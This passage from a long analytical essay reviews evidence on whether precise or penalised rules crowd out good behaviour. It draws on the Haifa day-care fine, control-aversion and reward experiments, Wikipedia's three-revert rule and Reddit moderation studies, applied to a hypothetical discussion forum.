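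The fine's small size can explain why it failed to deter parents, but not why lateness went up, because even a small fine makes being late slightly less attractive. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have worked. They also suggest that late pickups may have encouraged more late pickups, since a teacher who is already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for two. They conclude that they can't tell from their data whether parents had come to see lateness as a purchase or had learned that it was safe.

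The two explanations call for different remedies. If the forum's members infer from the account lock that a week's lock is the worst penalty they face, the moderators can correct them by saying they may still ban persistent offenders. If members instead come to see a week's lock as a fair exchange for a month of rudeness, that warning won't restore their sense of obligation.

### Checking the day-care result

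The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein found the result hard to believe. The blog post *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes his complaints that nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy and that he wasn't allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, then repeated the experiment in ten centres, used some of his suggestions, and got the managers' permission for him to telephone them.

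Lateness rose again in the six centres that introduced a fine, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. The researchers also recorded each family's lateness separately, and the families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness most. That fits poorly with the idea that a fine corrupts the most conscientious parents, although families who were often late may have had more use for the extra time. The follow-up is a few pages long and comes from the same two researchers, so it helps more with doubts about the original records than with whether other researchers would find the same thing.

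Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, tried to isolate the effect of a price. They paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with additional work. One group faced no fine for this, one a low fine and one a fine proportional to the additional work. The partner received any fine. On average, people did their tasks equally well in all three groups, but the fines made people with a cooperative outlook less reliable and those with a selfish outlook more reliable.

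In a fourth group, the fine went to the experimenter, and cooperative people became more reliable. This is good evidence for the price explanation, because a payment to the person who was let down can look like compensation, while a payment to an outsider can only be a punishment. But the explanation then doesn't quite fit Haifa, where the money went to the centre's owner and the teacher who waited got nothing. The forum's lock compensates nobody, so this evidence suggests that members are less likely to treat it as a price.

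Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied a French town that had more success with a fine. Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013, and late pickups fell by 40 per cent, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents before introducing the fine, and its announcements stressed the trouble that lateness caused staff, not what it cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

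Deschamps and Pénin think that these features protected parents' sense of duty, or even strengthened it. A simpler explanation is that the threat of exclusion kept parents in Asnières from concluding that a fine was the worst that could happen. The study compared one year with the next in a single town, so it can't show which feature mattered or how much lateness would have fallen anyway. Parents in Asnières also had less of a habit to break, since only about 0.6 per cent of pickups there were late before the fine, far fewer than in Haifa.

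### When a minimum suggests distrust

A requirement can offend people even if breaking it carries no penalty, because they may take it as a sign that somebody expected the worst of them. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player, the agent, started with 120 points and could give some to another player, the principal, who received double the amount given. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a small minimum or leave the agent free.

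With a minimum of 10 points, 72 agents gave an average of 23 points when the principal trusted them and 17.5 when the principal insisted on the minimum, so insisting cost the principals money. Agents didn't react this way when the experimenters imposed the minimum themselves, which suggests that they minded the principal's decision more than the restriction. The forum's members might similarly accept a box that came with the software but resent one that the moderators added because of them.

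Later experiments found resentment of control more often than they found a loss from it. Suppose that, without a minimum, four agents out of ten would give nothing and six would give 40 points each, an average of 24. With a minimum of 10, the first four give 10 each. If one of the other six takes offence and gives only 10, the average rises to 25, but if three do, it falls to 19. Whether the minimum raises the average depends on how many agents would have given nothing and how many take offence.

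Kessler and Leider (2013), in *Finding the Cost of Control*, review three attempts to repeat the original result. In the first, the loss to the principal was 5.3 points, close to the original 5.5, but each group had only 30 agents, so the loss could easily have been due to chance. That study also found that uncontrolled agents were more generous when the instructions described control as the power to "force" them, so some of the original effect may have come from the wording. In the second, principals did slightly better when they imposed the minimum. In the third, imposing it left them worse off in only one of three experiments played for money. In most of these studies, some agents did give less when controlled.

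Kessler and Leider then ran a large experiment of their own to find out when control backfires. Players took part in 20 rounds and could begin each one by making a non-binding agreement that whoever became the agent would give 40 points, which left both players with 80. Control meant a minimum of only 4. It left principals worse off only when four conditions held together:

- the players had agreed on the generous norm beforehand;
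- the principal imposed the minimum alone, and it bound only the agent;
- the minimum was too low to secure much by itself;
- the agent was someone who didn't impose minimums when acting as principal.

Principals gained from the minimum if there was no generous norm to damage, or if both players had agreed to it.

The planning forum could easily meet the first three conditions. Its regulars already share a norm of charity, the moderators would impose the rule, and filling in a box does very little to ensure understanding. If the members voted for the rule, the second condition would no longer hold. So the restatement rule is most likely to cause resentment in groups like this, which need it least, and to help in groups that never had much of a norm.

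### Changing only the wording

A fine and a minimum both do more than make a requirement precise. Chou, Halevy, Galinsky and colleagues (2017) came closer to testing precision alone in *The Goldilocks Contract*. In nine experiments, some in the laboratory and some with people doing real work, they gave people contracts that covered the same matters in either more specific or more general language. People with the more general contracts persisted longer, were more creative and cooperated more. The researchers argue that the general wording made people feel freer and therefore more interested in the task for its own sake.

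The benefit appeared only if the contract still provided enough structure, and only for clauses that controlled people's conduct, not for technical clauses that told them how to coordinate their work. On the forum, an exact rule about how to treat an opponent might therefore do harm, but one about where to post photographs of a building site should not. However, the experiments mostly gave brief tasks to people who had no history with one another. Forum members who have seen moderators apply "argue charitably" in five different ways may not feel freer under general wording.

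Being able to enforce a contract may also keep trust from developing. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan's *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002) found that binding contracts produced more cooperation at first than non-binding ones. But people attributed their partner's good behaviour to the binding contract, so they learned less about whether they could trust the partner without it. People with non-binding contracts credited the partner, and trust grew. Similarly, the cotton merchants learned most from one another's honesty when nobody enforced it.

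Other experiments point the opposite way, because people can also take an explicit number as a sign of what they ought to do. Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova's *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games* (2008) used a game in which each player decides how much to put into a common fund. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping their own money. The experimenters changed the minimum that players were obliged to contribute, but not what a player gained or lost by contributing a little more. The penalties were too weak to make contributing worthwhile for a selfish player.

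Players contributed more when the stated minimum was higher, even though their incentives hadn't changed. Raising the minimum partway through temporarily increased contributions, while lowering it didn't speed up the decline that is usual in these games. The obligation alone couldn't keep cooperation going, so the forum might see a good first month and then a slow return to old habits. Every player had an exact minimum, so the experiment shows that people respond to the number in a rule, but not that an exact rule works better than a vague one.

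### Paying people for what they already enjoy

Psychologists have a much larger body of evidence on crowding out, most of it about rewards. They distinguish intrinsic motivation, or doing something for its own sake, from doing it for a separate benefit. In a typical experiment, some people get a reward for working on an interesting puzzle and others don't. The experimenter then leaves the room and secretly observes how long each person keeps playing when there is no longer any reward for it.

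Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) combined 128 such experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies.

| Kind of reward | Effect on unrewarded time spent on the task afterwards, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| For taking part | −0.40 |
| For finishing | −0.36 |
| For doing well | −0.28 |
| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 |

An effect of −0.36 means that the average person rewarded for finishing the task spent less free time on it than about 64 per cent of those who weren't rewarded. Unexpected rewards made no difference, which suggests that the harm comes from working with the reward in mind. Praise helped, so this research gives moderators little reason to avoid thanking members for a fair summary.

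Other psychologists thought this made rewards look worse than they are. Judy Cameron, Katherine Banko and David Pierce argued in 2001, from their own meta-analysis, that tangible rewards did harm mainly when the task was interesting and the reward was only loosely connected to how well people did it. With dull tasks, people who had received a reward went on to do more in their free time. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the type of task. Few people enjoy filling in a restatement box, but some enjoy understanding an unfamiliar opinion, and a reward could affect the two quite differently.

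Both meta-analyses also measure what people do after the reward stops, while most employers care more about what they do while it lasts. Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford (2014) examined performance itself, in 183 studies with more than 200,000 participants. Intrinsically motivated people performed better whether or not they also had an incentive, but their motivation mattered less when the incentive depended directly on performance. Incentives better predicted how much people produced, while intrinsic motivation better predicted how well they did it. Many of these results are correlations, and people who are good at something tend to enjoy it, so they don't prove that enjoyment causes good work. But they fit the worry that the forum would get more restatements, and that their quality would be worse.

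A very small payment may work less well than a larger one or none at all. Gneezy and Rustichini report a related experiment in which everyone received 60 shekels for attending and then answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. The experimenters offered some people another 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer and didn't mention any such payment to others. The people offered 0.10 shekels did worst, even compared with those offered nothing extra. As with the Haifa fine, a trivial sum seems to have changed how people saw the task without giving them much reason to try.

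### When a score replaces the goal

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks that people given a score may care as much as before, but about the wrong thing. He calls this value capture. A person begins with values that are rich, subtle and hard to put into words. They then enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their decisions. One example in his paper *Value Capture* (2024) is Fitbit's step count. Someone might buy the device to get healthier and then give up swimming because lengths of a pool don't count as steps.

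Nguyen thinks this is harmful even when nobody is forced to adopt the number. Part of working out one's values is adjusting them to one's own character and circumstances, and a person who adopts a ready-made measure leaves that work to someone else. He compares such a measure to clothes bought off the rack. Choosing it freely doesn't make it fit any better, and a person who reasons with it every day may stop noticing where it fits badly. He draws on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools. Before rankings were published, applicants had to ask what kind of lawyer they wanted to be and which school would suit them. Afterwards, many just tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would admit them.

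In his book *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scores are so enjoyable in games and so dispiriting at work. Part of his answer is that players adopt a game's goal only temporarily. They pursue points for the sake of the struggle, and if the struggle is boring they can choose another game. People are judged by an institution's metric for years, and they usually can't swap it for one that suits them. By this reasoning, a weekend-long restatement contest would worry Nguyen much less than a permanent score beside each member's name.

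One objection to Nguyen's argument is that everyone gets most of their values from outside, including from parents and friends. A newcomer who learns charity by copying the regulars hasn't worked it out alone either. Nguyen can answer that the newcomer is free to adapt what they learned, while a metric has to stay the same for everybody, but this is a difference of degree. Another objection is that the simpler value may not always be worse than the one it replaces. Nguyen starts from a person whose values were already rich, and many forum arguments don't involve such a person. A member who used to care only about winning arguments, and who now cares about a perfect restatement record, has probably improved.

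There is also little direct evidence of how common value capture is, because a researcher would have to know what people valued before they saw the number. Jordan Etkin's *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016) is among the closest tests. In six experiments, people who could see a measure of an activity such as walking or reading did more of it but enjoyed it less, and were less likely to continue afterwards. Because nobody had set them a target or offered them a reward, this supports Ridgway's old suspicion that a measure meant only for information can still affect people. But Etkin found a loss of enjoyment, which is closer to crowding out than to value capture.

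The three problems are easy to confuse because the restatement count may rise in all of them. The differences between them would show if the forum stopped counting restatements.

| Problem | What the member wants while the count is running | What they do when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | To keep the account open with as little work as possible | Stops pasting, and otherwise behaves as before the rule |
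| Crowding out | To comply, but with less concern for the other person than before | Restates less than before the rule |
| Value capture | To restate, which now seems to be what charity means | Goes on restating, even where it helps nobody |

Better detection would stop much of the gaming, but it wouldn't help a captured member, who isn't cheating. Closer checking could worsen crowding out if members take it as a sign of distrust.

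### Telling the causes apart

The day-care notice changed several things at once. It replaced a general expectation of punctuality with an exact limit, which was generous because nobody paid until ten past four. It also added a payment and gave parents a clue about the manager. Any of these changes could have made parents less careful about being on time, so the study is poor evidence against precise rules as such, although people often cite it that way.

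The evidence that precision does harm by itself is the weakest. Only the contract experiments varied precision more or less alone, and they found harm from clauses that control people but not from clauses that coordinate them. The evidence against penalties is stronger but mixed. A fine seems most likely to backfire when it is small, when it looks like compensation, and when it leads people to expect that nothing worse will follow. The evidence is clearest for distrust, because agents reacted badly to a minimum set by a principal but not to the same minimum set by the experimenters. In later studies, however, showing distrust seldom left principals worse off overall unless a good norm was already in place.

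An experiment could separate the three by randomly varying the rule's wording ("argue charitably" or "restate the other person's view first"), the penalty (none or a week's lock) and who decided on the rule across several hundred small discussion groups. Who decided is hard to assign at random, since groups that vote for a rule may differ from groups that don't. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) solved this by letting every group vote, then having a computer override some of the votes at random. They could then compare groups that had voted the same way and ended up with the same rule, but differed in whether the rule came from the vote or the computer. A rule that fined players for failing to cooperate worked better in the groups that had chosen it themselves.

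In the discussion groups, readers who didn't know which rule applied would judge how fairly members described one another's views before the rule took effect, while it applied, and for a month after the researchers withdrew it. If exact wording did harm by itself, fairness would fall even in groups that had voted for the rule and faced no penalty. If distrust was the cause, fairness would fall mainly where someone else had imposed the rule. Half of the groups with a penalty would also read that moderators could still ban persistent offenders. If carelessness increased only in the other half, members had learned from the penalty what they could get away with, and their reasons for being charitable may not have changed.

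## Wikipedia's three-revert rule

Wikipedia's volunteers turned a norm into a measurable rule in 2004, and the public record of their edits shows some of what followed. Anyone can change almost any Wikipedia article. The software keeps every earlier version, so anyone can also undo, or "revert," a change. Most reverts remove vandalism. But an editor can also revert a change they disagree with, and the person who made it can then restore it. If the two keep reverting each other, they are in an edit war.

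The norm is that editors should settle disagreements by discussion. An editor who keeps restoring their preferred version breaks this norm even if that version is better. Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, "My edits were right, so it wasn't edit warring" is not a valid defence.

### From a guideline to a penalty

A limit of three reverts first applied to one editor, called Wik. In March 2004, Wikipedia's arbitrators put him on probation for three months, according to the announcements in the site's *March 14, 2004* (2004). If he reverted the same page more than three times in a day, he could lose his editing rights for 24 hours.

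By April, editors were discussing three reverts as a guideline for everyone, but had trouble enforcing it. One method was the quickpoll, a vote on whether to punish a user. On Wikipedia's quickpolls talk page (2004), the editor Cyan complained that this turned enforcement into "a popularity contest". Another editor described voting to ban both sides of a dispute and seeing one escape because voters thought that side was right. The guideline was already precise, but that alone had not made enforcement even-handed.

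Wikipedia established the three-revert rule in November 2004. Administrators, volunteers with the power to block accounts, began enforcing it. The number was already familiar, so the main change was probably the penalty. *Three-revert rule enforcement practices debated*, an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, describes a case from February 2005. Two editors had fought over the article on race, and one asked an administrator to block the other, a long-standing contributor named Steve Rubenstein. The administrator blocked both because both had broken the rule.

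### Four reverts of what?

Rubenstein didn't ask anyone to lift the block, but he questioned how administrators were applying the rule. The debate that followed was largely about whether the limit covered any reverts of the same article or only repeated reverts of the same material. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wanted a fairly literal reading because it kept enforcement simple. He conceded that a mechanical rule was problematic, but called it "necessary and useful" despite its "unfortunate negative side effects". His position is close to Schauer's argument for following a rule even where it fits badly.

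Applying the rule literally still required deciding which reverts counted, and editors could disagree about this even when they could all see the edits. The Signpost's *Block war and desysoping* (March 2005) reported on two editors, 172 and Silverback, who had each made three reverts in a fight over the history of Russia. 172 had also made a revert the day before, so Silverback reported him for making four. Another editor pointed out that the earlier revert concerned something else. An administrator blocked 172 anyway, and about two hours later 172 unblocked himself, insisting that he had not broken the rule.

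The current wording settles that argument by barring an editor from making more than three reverts on a single page within 24 hours, "whether involving the same or different material". The policy also defines a revert as any edit that undoes other people's work in whole or in part, even if the editor does it by hand. The table applies these definitions to some typical cases.

| What an editor does | Over the limit? | Likely response |
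|---|---|---|
| Reverts one paragraph twice and another twice on the same page in a day | Yes | Usually a 24-hour block for a first offence |
| Makes four reverting edits in a row, with nobody else editing in between | No, they count as one revert | None for that alone |
| Reverts three times from one account and once from another | Yes, the limit applies to the person | A block |
| Makes a fourth revert by mistake, then undoes it | Yes | An administrator may decide not to block |
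| Removes obvious vandalism ten times | No, this is exempt | None |
| Makes a fourth revert after 25 hours | No | Administrators usually treat it as edit warring |
| Restores the same sentence every week for months | No | An administrator may treat it as edit warring |

Other exemptions cover reverting oneself, most edits to one's own user page, and removing the work of banned users, clear copyright violations, illegal content or unambiguous spam. Editors may also remove libellous or poorly sourced claims about living people as often as they need to. Few well-meaning editors would dispute most of these cases. Where they might, as with claims about living people, the policy advises asking others before relying on the exemption. On contentious subjects, Wikipedia can impose a stricter rule that allows only one revert or no reverts.

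Another editor has to notice and report violations, because no program detects them. An administrator then decides whether to warn the violator, block them or do nothing. The rule therefore works as the planning forum's rule did before the automatic lock, and a popular editor may go unpunished because nobody reports them.

### What happened to repeated reverts

The best-known figures on the rule's effect come from *Temporal Analysis of the Wikigraph*, in which Buriol, Castillo and colleagues studied English Wikipedia's growth up to April 2006. They calculated the share of reverts that were double reverts, in which someone answers one revert with another. This share fell from 7.8 per cent to less than 4 per cent almost immediately after the rule took effect, and stayed below 5 per cent for the remaining year and a half of their data.

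Slow changes, such as a different mix of editors, can't easily explain a sudden fall. The fall also lasted, unlike the boost from a higher stated minimum in Galbiati and Vertova's experiment. But Buriol and colleagues had no comparison group, so something else that happened around the same time could have caused the fall. And if editors adopted the rule because edit warring had become unusually bad, some of the improvement might have happened without the rule.

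The outcome is also very close to what the rule counts. The rule allows a double revert, since each editor may revert three times, but it counts both of the reverts involved. The share would fall if editors started discussing their disagreements, but also if the less stubborn one gave up, or if both kept fighting by rewriting each other's sentences instead of reverting them. The figures don't show whether disputes ended sooner or articles got better, which was the point of the norm.

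Buriol and colleagues could also miss reverts that weren't labelled, because they searched edit comments for "revert" or "rv", which Wikipedia's one-click revert inserted automatically. Once reverts could lead to a block, editors had a reason to undo changes by hand and leave the label out. Suppose people in edit wars did this for three reverts in ten, and the search found a double revert only if both halves had the label. It would find 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of double reverts. Since most reverts were of vandalism, the total number of reverts found would barely change, and the measured share of double reverts would drop from 7.8 to about 3.8 per cent even if nobody reverted any less. Nothing in the study suggests that editors did this on such a scale, but its method couldn't have detected it.

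The share can also understate how much fighting was left, because the number of edits was growing by about 11 per cent a month, doubling every six and a half months. Even if the rule halved the rate of double reverts, their number would have returned to its previous level by the middle of 2005.

A better test is possible because every edit has a public time stamp. Researchers could identify reverts by comparing versions of an article, without relying on comments. They could then check whether fourth reverts are scarce in the hour before the limit expires and unusually common in the hour after, much as patients left English emergency departments just before four hours. Wikipedia's other language editions make their own rules, so those that had no limit in 2004 could serve as a comparison.

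### Staying just inside the limit

Editors could see the loophole without such analysis. Someone who reverts once every eight hours and one minute never makes more than three reverts in 24 hours, but makes about 20 in a week. In *Three reverts total*, the editor SheffieldSteel objects that the count starts again each day and that the rule itself does not stop a person from reverting day after day.

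SheffieldSteel's other objection is that the rule counts each editor's reverts separately, which encourages people to use sock puppets (extra accounts presented as other people) or recruit friends. If two editors take turns reverting a third, the third will reach the limit while neither of the others has made more than two reverts. This is partly intended. The policy advises editors to leave a necessary revert to someone else because a second person's agreement is evidence of consensus, but one editor with two accounts can fake that evidence.

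The rule now counts reverts by person, but administrators can't always tell who is behind an account. Shortly after Rubenstein's block, an account called Acidmonkey began making nonsensical edits to articles he had worked on. People suspected a user he had been arguing with. They never established a connection, and one editor who consulted a developer thought somebody was probably trying to frame that user.

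Wikipedia dealt with the timing loophole by letting administrators use judgment as well as count reverts. Under the policy, administrators will usually treat a fourth revert just outside the 24 hours as edit warring, especially if the editor has done it before. They can also act against someone who hasn't come close to the limit. *The three-revert rule*, a Wikipedia tip of the day, warns that anyone who makes three reverts, waits a day and starts again may be blocked for "gaming" the rule, and calls the rule "an electric fence, not an entitlement". Under Wikipedia's disruptive editing policy, staying within the limit is likewise no defence for a disruptive editor.

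Even with such a clause, the rule is still a bright line in one direction. Anyone can check whether an editor has broken it by making a fourth revert within 24 hours without an exemption, but an editor who makes only three might still be blocked. Kaplow's argument that people comply more readily with rules they can easily understand therefore applies to what the rule prohibits but not to what it permits. This seems a small loss, because the people who most need to know exactly how many reverts they can get away with are those the rule is meant to restrain. If administrators often blocked people who had reverted once or twice in good faith, the limit would protect nobody and the loss would be larger.

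In the summer of 2009, after a long discussion, editors merged the separate page on the three-revert rule into the general policy on edit warring. *Discussion Report and Miscellaneous Articulations* (Dank, 2009) quotes an editor, FT2, who thought the merger was overdue and wanted the principle to take precedence over "the one example where a hard line's drawn". FT2 also wanted more attention for conduct that is harder to act against, such as provocation, needling and stonewalling. An administrator can deal with a fourth revert in minutes, but may need hours to establish that someone has been stonewalling. Holmstrom and Milgrom had the same worry about bonuses, which can draw effort away from work that is harder to count.

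The rule started as a numerical limit tied to one person, became a guideline, acquired a penalty and then a set of definitions, and ended up as one clear case within a standard. Editors kept the limit throughout but stopped treating staying within it as enough.

### Why the early rules lasted

This kind of revision seems typical of Wikipedia, which rarely replaces its main norms. Heaberlin and DeDeo (2016), in *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, studied 1,976 pages that set out or discuss the English edition's norms. Only 169 were official policies or guidelines, while 1,255 were essays, which give optional advice.

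They measured each page's centrality, roughly the chance that a reader who keeps clicking links between these pages will arrive at it. For pages that existed in 2001, centrality that year correlated at 0.87 with centrality in 2015. The 20 most central pages all existed by the end of 2006, and most dated from before 2004, when Wikipedia had less than 3 per cent of its peak number of active editors. The page on edit warring, created in April 2003, ranked 19th.

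Age alone didn't make a page important, since many old pages remained obscure. Heaberlin and DeDeo suggest several reasons, all consistent with the data, why the early norms that became central stayed central. The norms may have worked well, or attracted people who already agreed with them. They may also have suited the founders better than later editors. For example, if the first editors were students who could answer criticism at any hour, they might have set norms that disadvantaged people with fixed working hours.

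Centrality also measures a page's prominence, so a page can stay central even if its text changes completely. Heaberlin and DeDeo think editors who dislike a central norm may find it more effective to reinterpret it than to replace it. The edit warring page stayed prominent while editors argued about what counted as a revert, added exemptions and merged another page into it. So an early rule can last a long time without becoming rigid, provided people can still amend it.

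One of Wikipedia's rules, "Ignore all rules", tells editors to ignore any rule that prevents them from improving Wikipedia. It is of little use in an edit war, because both sides believe they are improving the article, so an exception for improvements would excuse every violation. The three-revert rule instead exempts particular kinds of edit, and even someone who is reverting disruptive edits has to stay within the limit.

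### Did the rules drive newcomers away?

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) concluded that Wikipedia's efforts to control quality had caused the decline "at least in part". Some people blame the accumulated rules and usually cite this paper, but its argument was more about how editors treated newcomers than about the number of rules.

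Halfaker and colleagues examined newcomers' first editing sessions to judge whether they were acting in good faith. They counted anyone who edited again between two and six months later as having stayed. The proportion of newcomers acting in good faith held steady, but other editors rejected more of their contributions, and fewer of them stayed. Newcomers whose work was rejected were less likely to stay. Editors increasingly used software that could undo a change and send a prewritten warning in a click or two, and rejection through these tools was associated with a larger drop in retention. By mid-2008, three-quarters of new users received their first message from such a tool.

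These findings make it unlikely that the newcomers had become worse. They are weaker evidence against another rival explanation, that the encyclopedia was filling up. Newcomers in 2009 tended to work on articles four times as long as those newcomers worked on in 2004, and contributions to longer articles were more likely to be rejected. A beginner might therefore have had more trouble in 2009 even if editors had applied the same standards. Halfaker and colleagues reply that very few articles met Wikipedia's criteria for a good article, so there was plenty left to do. But an article can need a lot of work and still be hard for a beginner to improve.

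After Wikipedia introduced a formal process for proposing policies in 2005, editors created fewer new policies and rejected more changes to existing ones, especially changes by newer editors, who turned to writing essays. These findings show that newer editors had less influence over the rules, but not that they left for that reason. Someone who gives up after one session has probably never tried to change a policy.

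The dates also make it unlikely that the number of rules was the main cause. According to Heaberlin and DeDeo, more than half of the policies and guidelines existed by May 2005, before the number of active editors grew more than fivefold to its peak. The rules may still have become longer, or editors may have enforced them more strictly, but a count of pages would not show either change.

The three-revert rule could have helped or hurt newcomers. It limits how often one established editor can undo a beginner's work, but a beginner who doesn't know about the rule may break it by restoring their own text. The exemption for vandalism is a more obvious danger, since it allows unlimited reverts. The Wikipedia tip that describes the rule as an electric fence also warns that many editors mistake other edits for vandalism.

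Other wikis have followed a similar path to Wikipedia's, which suggests that its particular rules did not cause its decline. *Revisiting “The Rise and Decline” in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, 2018) repeated much of the analysis on wikis hosted by Wikia, now called Fandom. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2023) gives the sample as 740 wikis, but the researchers' own summary, *Is English Wikipedia’s ‘rise and decline’ typical?* (2018), gives 769. The average wiki grew, levelled off and then declined. Newcomers had more of their work reverted over time and were less likely to continue, and the two trends were related.

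An article in The Signpost (2020) notes that English Wikipedia began to decline around when Facebook became hugely popular, but that other communities peaked later, so a single outside event can't explain every decline. University of Washington (2025) reports that successful sites of this kind typically start to decline after five to seven years. Because so many communities share this pattern, it weakens the case that a rule specific to Wikipedia, such as the three-revert rule, caused its decline. The pattern is consistent with established members becoming less welcoming in all these communities. But the easy topics also run out in all of them, so if members do become less welcoming on every wiki, finding the same correlation on hundreds of wikis doesn't show which change causes the decline.

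Experiments can separate them better, though those on Wikipedia have mostly tested ways to help newcomers. Warncke-Wang and colleagues tested a homepage on 27 non-English Wikipedias that offered newcomers simple tasks, guidance and an experienced editor to ask for help. The overall gains were modest. They also describe an earlier controlled experiment in which newcomers invited to a friendly question-and-answer page were more likely to stay, while an interactive tutorial had no significant effect on how much people contributed. Personal contact may therefore do more to keep newcomers than a better explanation of how Wikipedia works. None of these experiments removed or relaxed a rule, so they don't show how many of the editors who left would have stayed under fewer rules.

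## Written rules on Reddit and LessWrong

Studies of Wikipedia's three-revert rule lacked a comparison group, but an experiment on Reddit had one. Reddit consists of thousands of communities whose volunteer moderators write their own rules. The moderators of one large community let a researcher choose at random which discussions displayed the community's rules.

### Showing newcomers the rules

The Reddit community r/science is for discussing scientific research. In 2016 it had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 moderators, who removed roughly half of the comments that newcomers posted. Matias (2019), in *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms*, reported the results of having a program put a notice at the top of some discussions but not others over 29 days. The notice, quoted in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion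 Groups*, mentioned the 1,200 moderators and warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice.

Matias counted a comment as following the rules if no moderator removed it. Seeing the notice might have made moderators stricter or more lenient, so they changed the community's code to hide from themselves which discussions had it.

The experiment covered 2,190 discussions of journal articles and 18,264 comments by newcomers. Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5 per cent chance of following the rules. The notice raised that chance by about 8 percentage points. According to Matias's summary, *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, the notice also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70 per cent on average, although some people had feared that strict rules would put newcomers off.

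Together, these two results mean more work for moderators. For every 100 newcomer comments without the notice, about 52 would follow the rules and 48 would break them. With the notice, there would be 170 comments, of which about 104 would follow the rules and 66 would break them. The calculation is rough because it combines two separate estimates, but in the first report, Matias (2016) also found 36 per cent more removals in ordinary discussions, counting comments by everyone, not just newcomers.

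The notice may not have changed anyone's behaviour. If the people behind the first 100 comments behaved as before, and 73 per cent of the additional 70 comments followed the rules, the overall rate would rise by the same 8 points. Matias acknowledges that the study can't distinguish better behaviour from a different set of commenters, because the software could observe only people who commented. The distinction matters to a community that hopes to reform rude members, though it may not matter to one that just wants more good comments.

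The experiment also varied only whether the rules were displayed. Moderators enforced the same rules in every discussion, so it didn't compare a community that had written rules with one that had none. For a newcomer who had never looked for the rules, the difference is still close to that between an unwritten norm and a written one. But the notice also threatened removal, which may account for some of the effect. Most of what it prohibited, such as abuse, takes judgment to identify. The result therefore supports telling newcomers what a group expects, as Freeman would have recommended, but provides little evidence about whether the expectation should be countable.

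In the first report's 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists, posting the rules seems to have had the opposite effect, reducing newcomers' comments by about 65 per cent. The notice in these sessions was longer and explained how students and academics could get a label showing their expertise, which may have made other people feel unwelcome. Matias hadn't planned this comparison, and 24 sessions is a very small sample, so the result is more a reason to test a notice's wording than evidence against notices.

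Reminders of norms have failed elsewhere. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people either one of several messages or none as they entered a simulated social media feed. Some messages described what other people do or approve of, but none of them significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. People had more reason to take the r/science notice seriously because it appeared above the discussion it applied to and listed what moderators would remove.

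### Rules and opinions in 5,225 communities

An experiment in one community can't show which rules suit others. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, collected 67,545 different rules from 5,225 communities that produced about two-thirds of Reddit's content. They used the Internet Archive's saved copies of each community's page to work out which rules it had at any time between April 2018 and December 2023. The median community had seven rules.

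The researchers used a language model to sort the rules by tone, target and topic, and checked its labels against 200 rules that two people had labelled. They used a second model to find 3.8 million posts and comments about how moderators ran a community, and to classify each as positive, neutral or negative. In an average community, 11 per cent were positive and 32 per cent negative.

Communities with a certain rule may differ from those without it in other ways. For example, 53 per cent of news communities have rules about links, compared with 34 per cent of other communities, so differences between communities with and without link rules could partly reflect differences between news and other topics. Leibmann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each community by one divided by the probability of its being in its group, with or without the rule. If that probability depended only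 on topic, a news community with a link rule would count as 1/0.53, or about 1.9 communities, and one without it as 1/0.47, or about 2.1. News would then make up the same share of both groups. Their calculation used community size as well as topic.

| Type of rule | Opinion of moderators, compared with communities without such a rule |
|---|---|
| Who may take part | More positive |
| How to format or tag posts | More positive, less negative |
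| Advertising and selling | More positive, less negative |
| What members should do | More positive |
| What members should not do | More negative |
| Bans | Less positive, more negative |
| What posts may contain | More positive and more negative |

The difference for rules about who may take part was 1.83 percentage points, which is sizeable when only 11 per cent of comments are positive. Anyone can check whether a post has the right tag, so exact rules apparently don't have to make moderators unpopular. Specific wording also did no harm in the technical clauses of the contract experiments. But conscientious moderators may write helpful formatting rules and also earn praise for other reasons, and weighting by size and topic doesn't correct for that.

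Members' opinion of their moderators is also only a proxy for how well a community works. Suppose 100 comments about the moderators include 11 positive and 32 negative ones. If a new rule excludes the people who wrote 8 of the negative comments, the positive share rises from 11 to 12 per cent, although nobody thinks better of the moderators. Rules about who may take part could easily have this effect. Leibmann and colleagues acknowledge that public comments may not match members' private opinions, and that a community has goals besides approval.

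They also compared opinion in the months after 6,645 rule additions with opinion in the year before. At first the positive share rose by 0.61 points and the negative share fell by 0.77. After about six months, neither differed significantly from the earlier level.

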